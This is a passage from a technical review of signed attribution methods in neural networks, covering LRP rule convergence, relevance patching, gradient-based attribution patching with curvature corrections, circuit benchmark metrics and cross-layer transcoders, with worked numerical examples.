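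Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters, into which they inserted short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. One output of the network had to detect sequences containing both patterns, a task that resembles taking a minimum. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less for this output. RevealCancel corrected the error. Using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers gave less noisy scores than using RevealCancel everywhere. They suggest this may be because convolutional units that stay off are receiving only noise.

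### How positive-only relevance loses the class

The z+ rule has several names, including deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. It produces clean maps that highlight recognisable objects, but Sixt and colleagues showed that these maps can be nearly independent of the output they are meant to explain.

Their argument starts from the shares. Under the z+ rule, every share is zero or positive, so each layer corresponds to a matrix with no negative entries, and the relevance map is the product of these matrices applied to the starting relevance. Suppose that every layer has two units and divides relevance according to

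M = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]]

The rows show how each upper unit divides its relevance between the two lower units. If one class starts with all its relevance on the left unit and another class starts with all of it on the right unit, their maps develop as follows:

| Layers | Left start | Right start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.676, 0.324 | 0.648, 0.352 |

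The eigenvalues of M are 1 and 0.7. The component for eigenvalue 1 is the same for both classes, and the component that distinguishes them is multiplied by 0.7 at every layer. After ten layers, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, of the difference remains. The product is then close to rank 1, so its rows are nearly multiples of a single vector. A different starting relevance can change the map's overall scale but hardly its pattern, and analysts usually normalise the scale away.

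Powers of a single matrix approach rank 1 whenever one eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than all the others, even if some entries are negative. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues is stronger because each layer can have a different matrix. Under this theorem, an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank 1 if the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. The columns of a non-negative matrix all point into the same quadrant and span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes them with non-negative weights, so the new columns stay inside the cone. Under the theorem's conditions, the cone narrows toward a single direction.

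Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations with random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast. Convolution slows convergence because each unit passes relevance only to nearby positions. Convergence can then happen separately at each position, in which case later layers can still change which regions are bright but not the details within them.

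Sixt and colleagues used the z+ rule to explain a trained VGG-16's scores for two classes, Persian cat and King Charles spaniel, on the same image. The two relevance maps were almost identical. The last layer, which distinguishes the two classes, had almost no influence on the maps.

### Which rules converge in practice

The theorem does not cover rules with β above zero, because their matrices have negative entries. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence directly by replacing the relevance at the top of the network with random vectors and sending each one back through the same layers. They compared the resulting maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps differ only in scale. They used 200 ImageNet images, with five random vectors per image.

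The z+ rule converged fastest. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also reached a similarity of at least 0.99 in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so including some negative relevance is not enough to prevent convergence. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker in VGG-16 but still considerable in ResNet-50, and the maps became noisier. The basic rule did not converge, as expected, because it is equivalent to gradient times input.

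DeepLIFT did not converge either. It carries positive and negative relevance separately, and relevance crosses from one to the other at negative weights, much as the two running totals for gross flow swap. When Sixt and colleagues removed this crossing, DeepLIFT converged too, which suggests that keeping a separate total for negative relevance helps only if the two totals can mix.

Two further tests gave the same grouping. Converging methods produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class, and their maps changed little when Sixt and colleagues randomised the network's later layers.

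Some researchers had already noticed that these maps depended too little on the class and proposed repairs. One repair applies the basic rule to the final dense layers and an alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, this made the brightness of different regions depend on the class, but convergence resumed once the relevance reached the convolutional layers. Another repair subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the small remaining differences easier to see, but Sixt and colleagues found that it does not fix the convergence itself.

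### Input alignment and averaged relevance

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that positive-only rules recover part of the input. They use this to explain why the resulting maps highlight the right objects, and why erasing the highlighted pixels changes the prediction, even if the maps do not depend on the decision. They group the z+ rule with guided backpropagation, which sets negative relevance to zero at every ReLU, and with other methods that drop negative terms in the backward pass.

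In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, a hidden unit is active only if its weight vector points within 90 degrees of the input. If the backward pass adds the active units' weight vectors with positive factors, the components perpendicular to the input tend to cancel, and the sum points roughly along the input. Negative factors would reverse some of the vectors and disrupt this alignment. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with enough units whose random weights favour no direction, the resulting map approximates the input. A second theorem, for orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, supports extending the idea to several layers.

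Trained weights do not meet these conditions well, and the alignment in a trained VGG-16 was weaker than in one with random weights. The trained network's maps lost colour and background but kept the edges of the main object. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that the maps show the information the network uses, which would explain why erasing the highlighted pixels changes its decision.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their input alignment account against the rank-1 argument. Randomising the upper layers of VGG-16 left the maps similar, but removing most of the weights in those layers changed them considerably. They argue that if the maps converged to rank 1, they would be insensitive to both changes. The experiment is weaker evidence than this suggests, because removing weights can create the zero columns that the theorem excludes, and because convolutional networks may converge only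 position by position. A better argument for input alignment is that it also applies to guided backpropagation, which is not a product of non-negative matrices.

The two accounts lead to much the same conclusion about signed tracing. Zheng and colleagues hold that even negative attributions mark information that the network used, and they do not treat these attributions as scores for or against a class. A bright region in a positive-only map may therefore contain evidence for several classes or against the chosen one.

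In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) offer another explanation for the insensitivity to later layers. They study averages of maps over altered copies of an image, a common way to reduce noise, and ask how quickly the average converges. This depends on the range of values a map can take. The bound on this range grows with the size of the weights for gradients, but not for the alpha-beta rule, because each share is a ratio in which the overall scale of the weights cancels. With β = 0 and a starting relevance of 1, the total relevance at any layer stays between 0 and 1.

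With β above zero, the positive relevance after t layers totals at most 2^(t−1) × (1 + β)^t. For β = 1 and ten layers, this bound is 524,288, although the net relevance is still 1. In the worst case, the rule can therefore create large amounts of opposing relevance while conserving the total.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the independence from weight size explains why randomising later layers changes LRP maps so little. The bound alone can't establish this, since a map could change completely while staying within the same range. The rank-1 argument is more direct because it concerns the map's pattern.

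Their experiments compared two separate averages of maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. With 25 noisy copies in each average, the typical distance between the two averages in ResNet-50 was 447 times larger for the gradient than for the z+ rule, and 69 times larger than for β = 1. After they scaled the maps to equal length, these ratios fell to 2.2 and 1.0, so most of the difference in ResNet-50 came from the numerical scale of the maps. Faster settling also isn't evidence of a better explanation, because a map that ignored the class could settle very quickly.

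### Relevance in transformers

Plain gradient times input breaks conservation where a transformer multiplies computed quantities together or rescales its residual stream. For instance, if two computed numbers 2 and 3 multiply to give 6, gradient times input assigns 6 to each, or 12 in total. The half rule assigns 3 to each, so the total is 6.

Normalisation has the opposite problem. Doubling a vector before normalisation doesn't change the result, so the gradient-times-input terms that pass through the normalisation must sum to zero. For example, a simplified version that divides a vector by its length turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). For the first output, 0.6, gradient times input assigns +0.384 to the 3 and −0.384 to the 4. The usual LRP rule treats the length as a constant and assigns 0.6 and 0, which restores conservation.

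That repair omits a real inhibitory effect. Raising the 4 lowers the first output because it increases the length by which the 3 is divided. Setting the 4 to zero raises the output from 0.6 to 1, whereas a contribution of 0 predicts no change. Conservation can therefore conflict with a correct causal sign, and the frozen rule preserves conservation rather than the sign.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the other common rules. For smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by a gate Φ(x) between 0 and 1, the rule treats the gate as a constant. In attention, a similar rule treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance reaches the queries and keys that determined where the head attended. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the attention weights, splitting it between the factors of each product.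 It can therefore assign relevance to a token that changed where a head attended, even if the head copied nothing from that token.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use these rules to estimate what activation patching would show. Their method, relevance patching or RelP, multiplies the planned change in a component's activation by a coefficient:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on the original prompt) · ρ

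Attribution patching uses the gradient for ρ. RelP uses the LRP coefficient, defined so that activation times ρ equals the component's relevance on the original prompt. Both methods compute the estimates for all components with two forward passes and one backward pass.

A GELU unit shows how the choice can affect the sign. At x = −1 the gate is 0.159, but the gradient is −0.083 because the function dips below zero for negative inputs. If patching changes x from −1 to +1, the unit's output rises by 1. The gradient predicts a change of 2 × (−0.083) = −0.17, while the frozen gate, which RelP uses, predicts 2 × 0.159 = +0.32. RelP's prediction has the correct sign but is only about a third of the actual change. If x changes only from −1 to −0.9, the output falls by 0.007, so the gradient has the correct sign and the frozen gate does not. RelP's coefficient therefore suits large swaps between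 prompts better than small adjustments.

The conservation property also applies only to the original prompt, so it doesn't guarantee accurate patching estimates. If a ReLU's input is 2, its activation is 2 and the coefficient is 1, so relevance is conserved. Changing the input to −1 changes the output by −2, but the estimated change is −3.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real activation patching in eight language models. They measured effects on the logit difference using 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must choose between two names, the kind of task Zhang and Nanda studied. The table gives each estimate's correlation with real patching for four of the models, rounded to two decimals, with the gradient before the slash and RelP after it.

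| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had a higher correlation than the gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where the gradient already did well. The gains were largest for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP improved on the gradient, but its correlation was still mediocre.

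The improvement in these experiments came from the rules for normalisation, activation functions and, in the models that have them, multiplicative gates. It did not come from favouring positive relevance, because the experiments used the basic rule for linear layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, which may partly explain the smaller gains there.

A high correlation also doesn't guarantee correct signs. If the true effects of three components are −1, 0 and +1 and the estimates are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect, but the component that lowers the output appears to raise it. A few components with large effects can also dominate the correlation and hide errors in the rest. Before calling a component inhibitory, an analyst still needs to check its sign by patching it.

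In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the sparse autoencoder features that Pythia-70M uses to match a verb to its subject, as in choosing between "has" and "have". They kept the features with the highest scores and replaced the rest with their average activations. On sentences held out from the search, they then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully ablated model's score) / (full model's score − fully ablated model's score)

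A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits of about 100 features recovered most of the behaviour, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, and somewhat more faithful for neurons. Integrated Gradients needed ten steps along the line between the two inputs. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since used RelP to build attribution graphs from the MLP neurons of larger models.

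## Gradient estimates of signed effects

RelP is a variant of attribution patching, which uses the plain gradient to estimate the results of activation patching. Such estimates save a lot of computation in large models. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*), and patching them one at a time would take as many runs.

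### A straight-line estimate of patching

Let M be the output of interest, such as a logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a. The component has activation a′ on the other prompt, and δ = a′ − a. Activation patching measures

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces M with the straight line (or flat plane) that touches it at a:

estimated effect = δ · (gradient of M at a)

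One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component, and a single backward pass gives every gradient. As with ablation, the estimated effect of patching in a component's activation from a corrupted prompt is negative if the component supports the answer.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the same formula to edges, where a patch reaches only one chosen later component, as in path patching. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect as

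estimated effect of edge u → v = (change in u's output) · (gradient of M at v's input)

In the small network with three paths, where y = 4a − 2b and b = ReLU(3x − a), suppose a patch changes a from 2 to 0. The estimate for the edge a → y is −2 × 4 = −8. Raising a by 1 lowers b by 1, which raises y by 2, so the estimate for the edge a → b is −2 × 2 = −4. Their sum, −12, is the estimate for a as a whole, and it equals the true effect because the ReLU stays active. A component's estimate is always the sum of the estimates for its outgoing edges. If a component has two outgoing edges with estimates of +8 and −8, its own estimate is zero, and the two influences are visible only in the edge scores.

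### Where the sign is lost

The formula produces signed numbers, but many studies discard the sign. Syed and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keep the top k as the circuit, so an edge that supports the answer can enter the circuit with the same score as one that opposes it. They also take the absolute value before averaging over prompts. Kramár and colleagues do the same, and state that they study the size of the effect although its sign may be of interest.

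The order of the two operations matters. Suppose three components have these effects on two prompts:

| Effects | Average | Absolute value of the average | Average of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| +2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging so that the effects of a component that helps half the time and hurts half the time don't cancel out. But the resulting score is the same for that component as for one that always helps or always hurts. For a signed trace, the analyst has to keep the signed estimate for every prompt.

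Some newer methods compute unsigned scores from the start. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank attention heads and MLP matrices by how consistent their gradients are across paraphrases of a prompt, which removes the need for a corrupted prompt. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and related methods. Their score is the product of two non-negative quantities, so it can show that a head matters to a task but not whether the head helps or hurts.

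### An early comparison with real patching

Syed and colleagues checked their estimates against real patching on a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. The match was weak, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two. That conclusion is doubtful because scatter alone could produce this slope. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and a least-squares line through two equally spread sets of scores with that correlation would also have a slope of about 0.52.

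They did find clear overestimates among the outliers. For one edge, they moved the activation gradually from its original value to its corrupted one and plotted the logit difference along the way. The curve rose steeply at first and then flattened, so extrapolating from the initial slope gave a larger rise than the full patch produced.

EAP nevertheless recovered the known circuits for two of three tasks better than ACDC, an automated search that uses real patching. Recovering a circuit only requires that its edges score higher than the others. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference circuits are imperfect because people found them by hand. The R² of 0.27 comes from one small model in 2023. In the later tests of RelP, the gradient did much better than this for some models and component types, and worse for others.

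Some choices of M also make attribution patching fail completely. One example is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero before any patch and never negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates that no component has any effect.

### When direct and indirect effects nearly cancel

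Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large true effects but small estimates, which are never checked in their workflow because they run real patching only on the components with the highest estimates. Overestimates do little harm, since patching shows which of these components don't matter and gives the sign of those that do.

One reason gradient estimates miss components is that direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a patch has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, so the true effect is +1. The gradient estimates the direct effect correctly because that route is nearly linear, but the indirect route passes through several nonlinear layers, and the gradient overestimates the size of its effect by 10%, giving −9.9. The total estimate is then +0.1, a tenth of the true effect, and the component ranks below others with true effects of 0.2. With a 12%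 error, the indirect estimate would be −10.08 and the total would be −0.08, which has the wrong sign. The error is small compared with the indirect effect but large compared with the total effect.

GradDrop, one of two repairs that make up the AtP* method, disrupts the cancellation. For each layer in turn, it sets to zero the gradient that flows back through whatever that layer adds to the residual stream, and estimates every component again. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its original value. The final score combines the estimates:

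GradDrop score = average over prompts of [1/(L − 1) × sum over layers ℓ of |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|]

where L is the number of layers. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping a component's own layer always gives that component an estimate of zero.

Suppose the component above is in the first layer of a five-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 3. Dropping layer 1 gives 0, dropping layer 2, 4 or 5 gives 0.1 each time, and dropping layer 3 leaves only the direct effect, 10. The score is (0 + 0.1 + 10 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 ≈ 2.6. The component now ranks high enough to be checked with real patching. But 2.6 is no better than 0.1 as an estimate of the true effect of 1, and the absolute values remove the sign. GradDrop is useful for deciding what to patch, and patching then measures the signed effect.

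The method needs L extra backward passes, or about half that if the experimenter reuses intermediate results. This takes little compute compared with patching millions of neurons, but for a deep model it takes many times as much as plain attribution patching.

To test whether cancellation caused the missed components, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. They used Pythia-12B and a pair of prompts in which the model names the country of a city, Barcelona in one and Beijing in the other. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Two of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect cancels 11.2 of every 12.2 units of direct effect, so an error of only 9% in the indirect part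 would bring the estimate to zero. For a ratio of 5.35, the error would have to be 23%.

The third neuron had a ratio of 0 because it had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain that miss. Two indirect effects through different layers could still cancel, and GradDrop would separate those too. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts.

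The other repair corrects gradient estimates for saturated attention. When a head already attends almost entirely to one token, small changes barely affect its attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if the patch would redirect the head. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of its score. Lowering that score from 6 to 0 reduces the weight from 0.998 to 0.5, but the gradient at 6 predicts a reduction of only 0.015. AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. For the attention components on the city prompts, it corrected more of the misses than GradDrop did.

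Even with both repairs, AtP* can miss components. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch the remaining components in random subsets and use the results to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, an upper limit on the largest effect they missed.

### Adding the curvature

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the gradient changes along the patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect as

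true effect = δ · gradient + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. If M(a) = a − a² and a patch moves a from 0 to 2, the gradient at 0 is 1 and predicts a change of +2. The second derivative is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4, and the corrected estimate is −2. This is exactly right, since M falls from 0 to −2.

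The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, not the whole Hessian, which would be very large. A program can compute this product by calculating the gradient, taking its dot product with δ, and differentiating the result. On the models that Zhang and Wang timed, the corrected calculation took about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

They also use the correction to flag untrustworthy estimates before anyone runs a real patch:

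reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · gradient|

A score near 0 means the curvature term is small compared with the estimate. A score near 1 means the two are about the same size, so the curvature term can double the estimate or cancel it. If the score is above 1, the curvature term can reverse the estimate's sign. For example, if the estimate is +1 and the curvature term is −1.2, the corrected effect is −0.2. If the curvature term is +1.2, the corrected effect is +2.2. The score is 1.2 in both cases, so the analyst needs the sign of the curvature term to tell a reversal from an underestimate.

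Attribution patching underestimated the effect of a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names. In the task of choosing between two names, the head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The correction had the same sign as the estimate, so the score did not indicate a wrong sign, even though it was well above 1.

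In a larger test on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged every component with a score above 0.3. These made up 40% of all components and included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is therefore better for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which are wrong.

### Local and downstream curvature

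Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to a patch rather than from the patched component's own nonlinearity. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of a neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

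The comparison is less decisive than these numbers suggest. If a neuron receives z and outputs a = f(z), the chain rule gives

second derivative of M with respect to z = f″(z) × M′(a) + f′(z)² × M″(a)

The first term is local curvature multiplied by the downstream gradient, and the second is downstream curvature. The local estimate that Zhang and Wang test uses f″(z) but omits the downstream gradient M′(a), so it can be badly wrong even when the neuron's own nonlinearity causes most of the error.

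Their own results suggest that most of the error for neurons arises in the activation function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches to the function's input and 4.3% for patches to its output, although the later network is the same in both cases. Kramár and colleagues chose to patch neurons after the activation function because M is more nearly linear there, which agrees with this result. The downstream explanation is more convincing for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a fixed matrix, with no further nonlinearity in the head.

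### Results of the correction

When δ is large, a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into K equal steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at the start of each. This shrinks the error bound in proportion to 1/K². The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
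|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, two names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |

In Pythia-410M, the single correction more than doubled the error. On factual prompts, most of the error remained even with five steps. The estimate should eventually reach the exact effect as steps are added, so either five steps are far too few for these prompts or the error has another source.

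Zhang and Wang also checked whether better estimates identify the right heads. For the two names in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and the corrected version found all 20. In a task where the model completes a range of years such as "from 1732 to 17", using five steps raised the average share of the top five heads recovered from 70.1% to 83.2%. The ranking over all heads hardly changed, so the gains came from a few heads near the cutoff. All these rankings use absolute values, so they don't test whether the correction gives more components the right sign.

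For sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching was already accurate, with correlations above 0.999 between estimated and true effects. A feature usually makes up only a small part of the residual stream, so patching it changes the activation only slightly, and a linear approximation works well for small changes.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which Zhang and Wang wrote with Minxing Zheng, describes a method that doesn't need second derivatives. The method runs real patching on a few prompts from a task and records the error that attribution patching makes for each component. If the error recurs, its direction can be used to correct the component's average effect on later prompts, and its size shows which components to patch again. The paper tests the method on controlled language tasks in transformers. The measurements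 become worthwhile only with repeated use, so the method suits long analyses of a single task.

### A kink that the reliability score misses

The function y = |x| shows how the reliability score can fail. Suppose a patch moves x from 2 to −3. The gradient at 2 is 1 and δ is −5, so attribution patching predicts a change of −5. The true change is 3 − 2 = +1, so the estimate has the wrong sign and five times the true magnitude. Because the second derivative at 2 is zero, the reliability score is 0 and the corrected estimate is still −5.

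Zhang and Wang's theory does not cover this case. They assume that M is twice continuously differentiable along the whole line from a to a + δ, and that the Hessian changes at a limited rate along it (a Lipschitz condition). The function |x| breaks the first assumption because it has a corner at 0, between 2 and −3. ReLU networks can easily contain such corners, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The models Zhang and Wang tested use smooth activation functions, but smoothness alone doesn't solve the problem. The function √(x² + 0.0001) is smooth everywhere and almost identical to |x|. It satisfies the assumption, but its Hessian changes so fast near 0 that the bound on the remainder is too large to be useful. Its reliability score for the same patch is about 0.00003, because the score is calculated at one end of the patch and doesn't account for a sharp bend elsewhere along it.

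Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the Hessian changes by measuring it at three points along each patch. The resulting error bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The other pairs show that three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest.

Taking more steps helps with |x|. The estimate is 0 with two steps and +0.71 with seven, which has the right sign.

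### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Integrated Gradients also evaluates the gradient at several points. When a patch changes x from 2 to −3, the gradient of |x| is +1 on two fifths of the line between them and −1 on the other three fifths. The average gradient is −0.2, and multiplying it by the change in x, −5, gives the exact effect, +1. In practice, experimenters approximate the average with a limited number of points.

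There are several ways to do this in a network, and they estimate different quantities. Zhang and Wang move one head's activation from its original value to its patched one while holding the other heads at their original values. With enough points, this gives the exact effect of patching that head, but every head needs its own series of backward passes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per head requires 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that a single task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor. With the same amount of computation, their five-step correction tied with this method on seven of nine smaller tasks and did better on the other two.

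EAP-IG needs much less computation because it moves everything at once. In EAP-IG-inputs, the experimenter moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in a few steps and averages the gradients for all edges together. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses five steps. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, moves the activations of one layer at a time, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

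EAP-IG moves all the sources together, so it divides their joint effect among them instead of measuring each one separately. Suppose M = p × q and the patch changes both p and q from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone lowers M by 1, as the gradient at the start correctly predicts. Averaging the gradient along the joint line gives each of them −0.5, which adds up to the joint change of −1. In this example, the averaged value is the worse estimate of the effect of changing only p.

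### How circuit benchmarks treat negative effects

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits, and had to decide how to count components that lower the model's score on a task. They noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two aims. One is to find the components that help with the task, and the other is to find every component with a strong effect in either direction.

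They therefore use two metrics, both based on faithfulness, a ratio that equals 0 for a fully ablated model and 1 for the full model. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit that leaves out components opposing the answer can have a faithfulness above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

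To build the circuits, the benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. In a made-up model that illustrates the difference, four components add +5, −4, +3 and +2 to the logit difference, for a total of 6, and the fully ablated model scores 0. The last two columns average over the four circuit sizes.

| Order of adding components | Faithfulness at each size | CPR | CMD |
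|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: +5, +3, +2, −4 | 0.83, 1.33, 1.67, 1 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Absolute: +5, −4, +3, +2 | 0.83, 0.17, 0.67, 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mixed: +5, +3, −4, +2 | 0.83, 1.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.96 | 0.21 |

The signed ranking gives the best CPR, as expected. The absolute ranking has the worst CMD of the three, even though it places the −4 component early and CMD is meant to count negative effects. When that component is added before enough positive ones, the small circuit performs much worse than the full model.

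*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because it penalises methods for correctly detecting negative components. The objection is fair if the aim is to list every component with a strong effect, but when negative components enter the circuit matters if the aim is to find a small circuit that behaves like the full model.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) chose edges from EAP-IG scores by reserving a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, then filling the rest by absolute score. On validation data for indirect object identification, this lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 in GPT-2 small but raised it slightly in Gemma-2-2B. The best share to reserve differed between models and tasks, so an analyst can't know in advance how much inhibition a circuit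 of a given size should contain.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that some signs are unstable. Across ten random samples of the training data, 9.1% of edges changed sign in GPT-2 small on the two names, and 6.5% did in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Removing edges whose average score was not clearly positive or negative raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task, but it worsened CMD in four, including an increase from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5 on the two names. Some of the removed edges were apparently needed to reproduce the full model's behaviour, even though their average effect had no reliable sign.

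In the original benchmark results, EAP-IG-inputs did best on average over both metrics. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later adapted the benchmark's gradient methods to use RelP. Zhang and Wang applied their correction to edges and compared it with EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on six combinations of model and task. With five steps, the correction had a higher CPR and a lower CMD than both methods in five of the six. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the two-names task, where EAP-IG-inputs had a higher CPR (3.29 against 2.15) and plain EAP had the lowest CMD.

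A more accurate estimate of each edge's effect does not always lead to a better circuit. Mueller and colleagues also ranked edges by real activation patching, which has no approximation error for the prompts it uses. On the two-names task, this gave the best CMD in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, it gave a CMD of 0.49, while plain EAP reached 0.15 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.02. They suggest they may have used too few prompts because real patching is so slow. They also point out that patching one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

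## Signed edges in attribution graphs

A gradient gives the exact effect of a patch if the route from the source to the target is linear. Attribution graphs, which describe how a model computed its output on one prompt, rely on this. Their nodes are mostly features, and each edge is a signed number, the amount that one node adds to the input of another. To make the routes between features linear, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and held attention and normalisation at their values on the prompt. They extended a procedure that Dunefsky and colleagues developed for transcoders that write to a single layer.

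### Training the cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. If several layers do the same job, each needs its own copy of the feature, and a trace has to pass through all the copies. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

feature activations at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc of layer ℓ × residual stream at layer ℓ)

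estimated MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over layers k up to ℓ of (W_dec from k to ℓ × feature activations at layer k)

JumpReLU returns its input unchanged if the input is above a threshold and zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimated and the real MLP outputs, added up over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

penalty = λ × sum over features of tanh(c × length of the feature's output vectors × activation)

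Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends mainly on how many features are active and much less on how strongly. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight, and c sets how soon it levels off.

Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

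Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in attribution graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other in later layers. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph omits part of the model's computation.

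### The local replacement model

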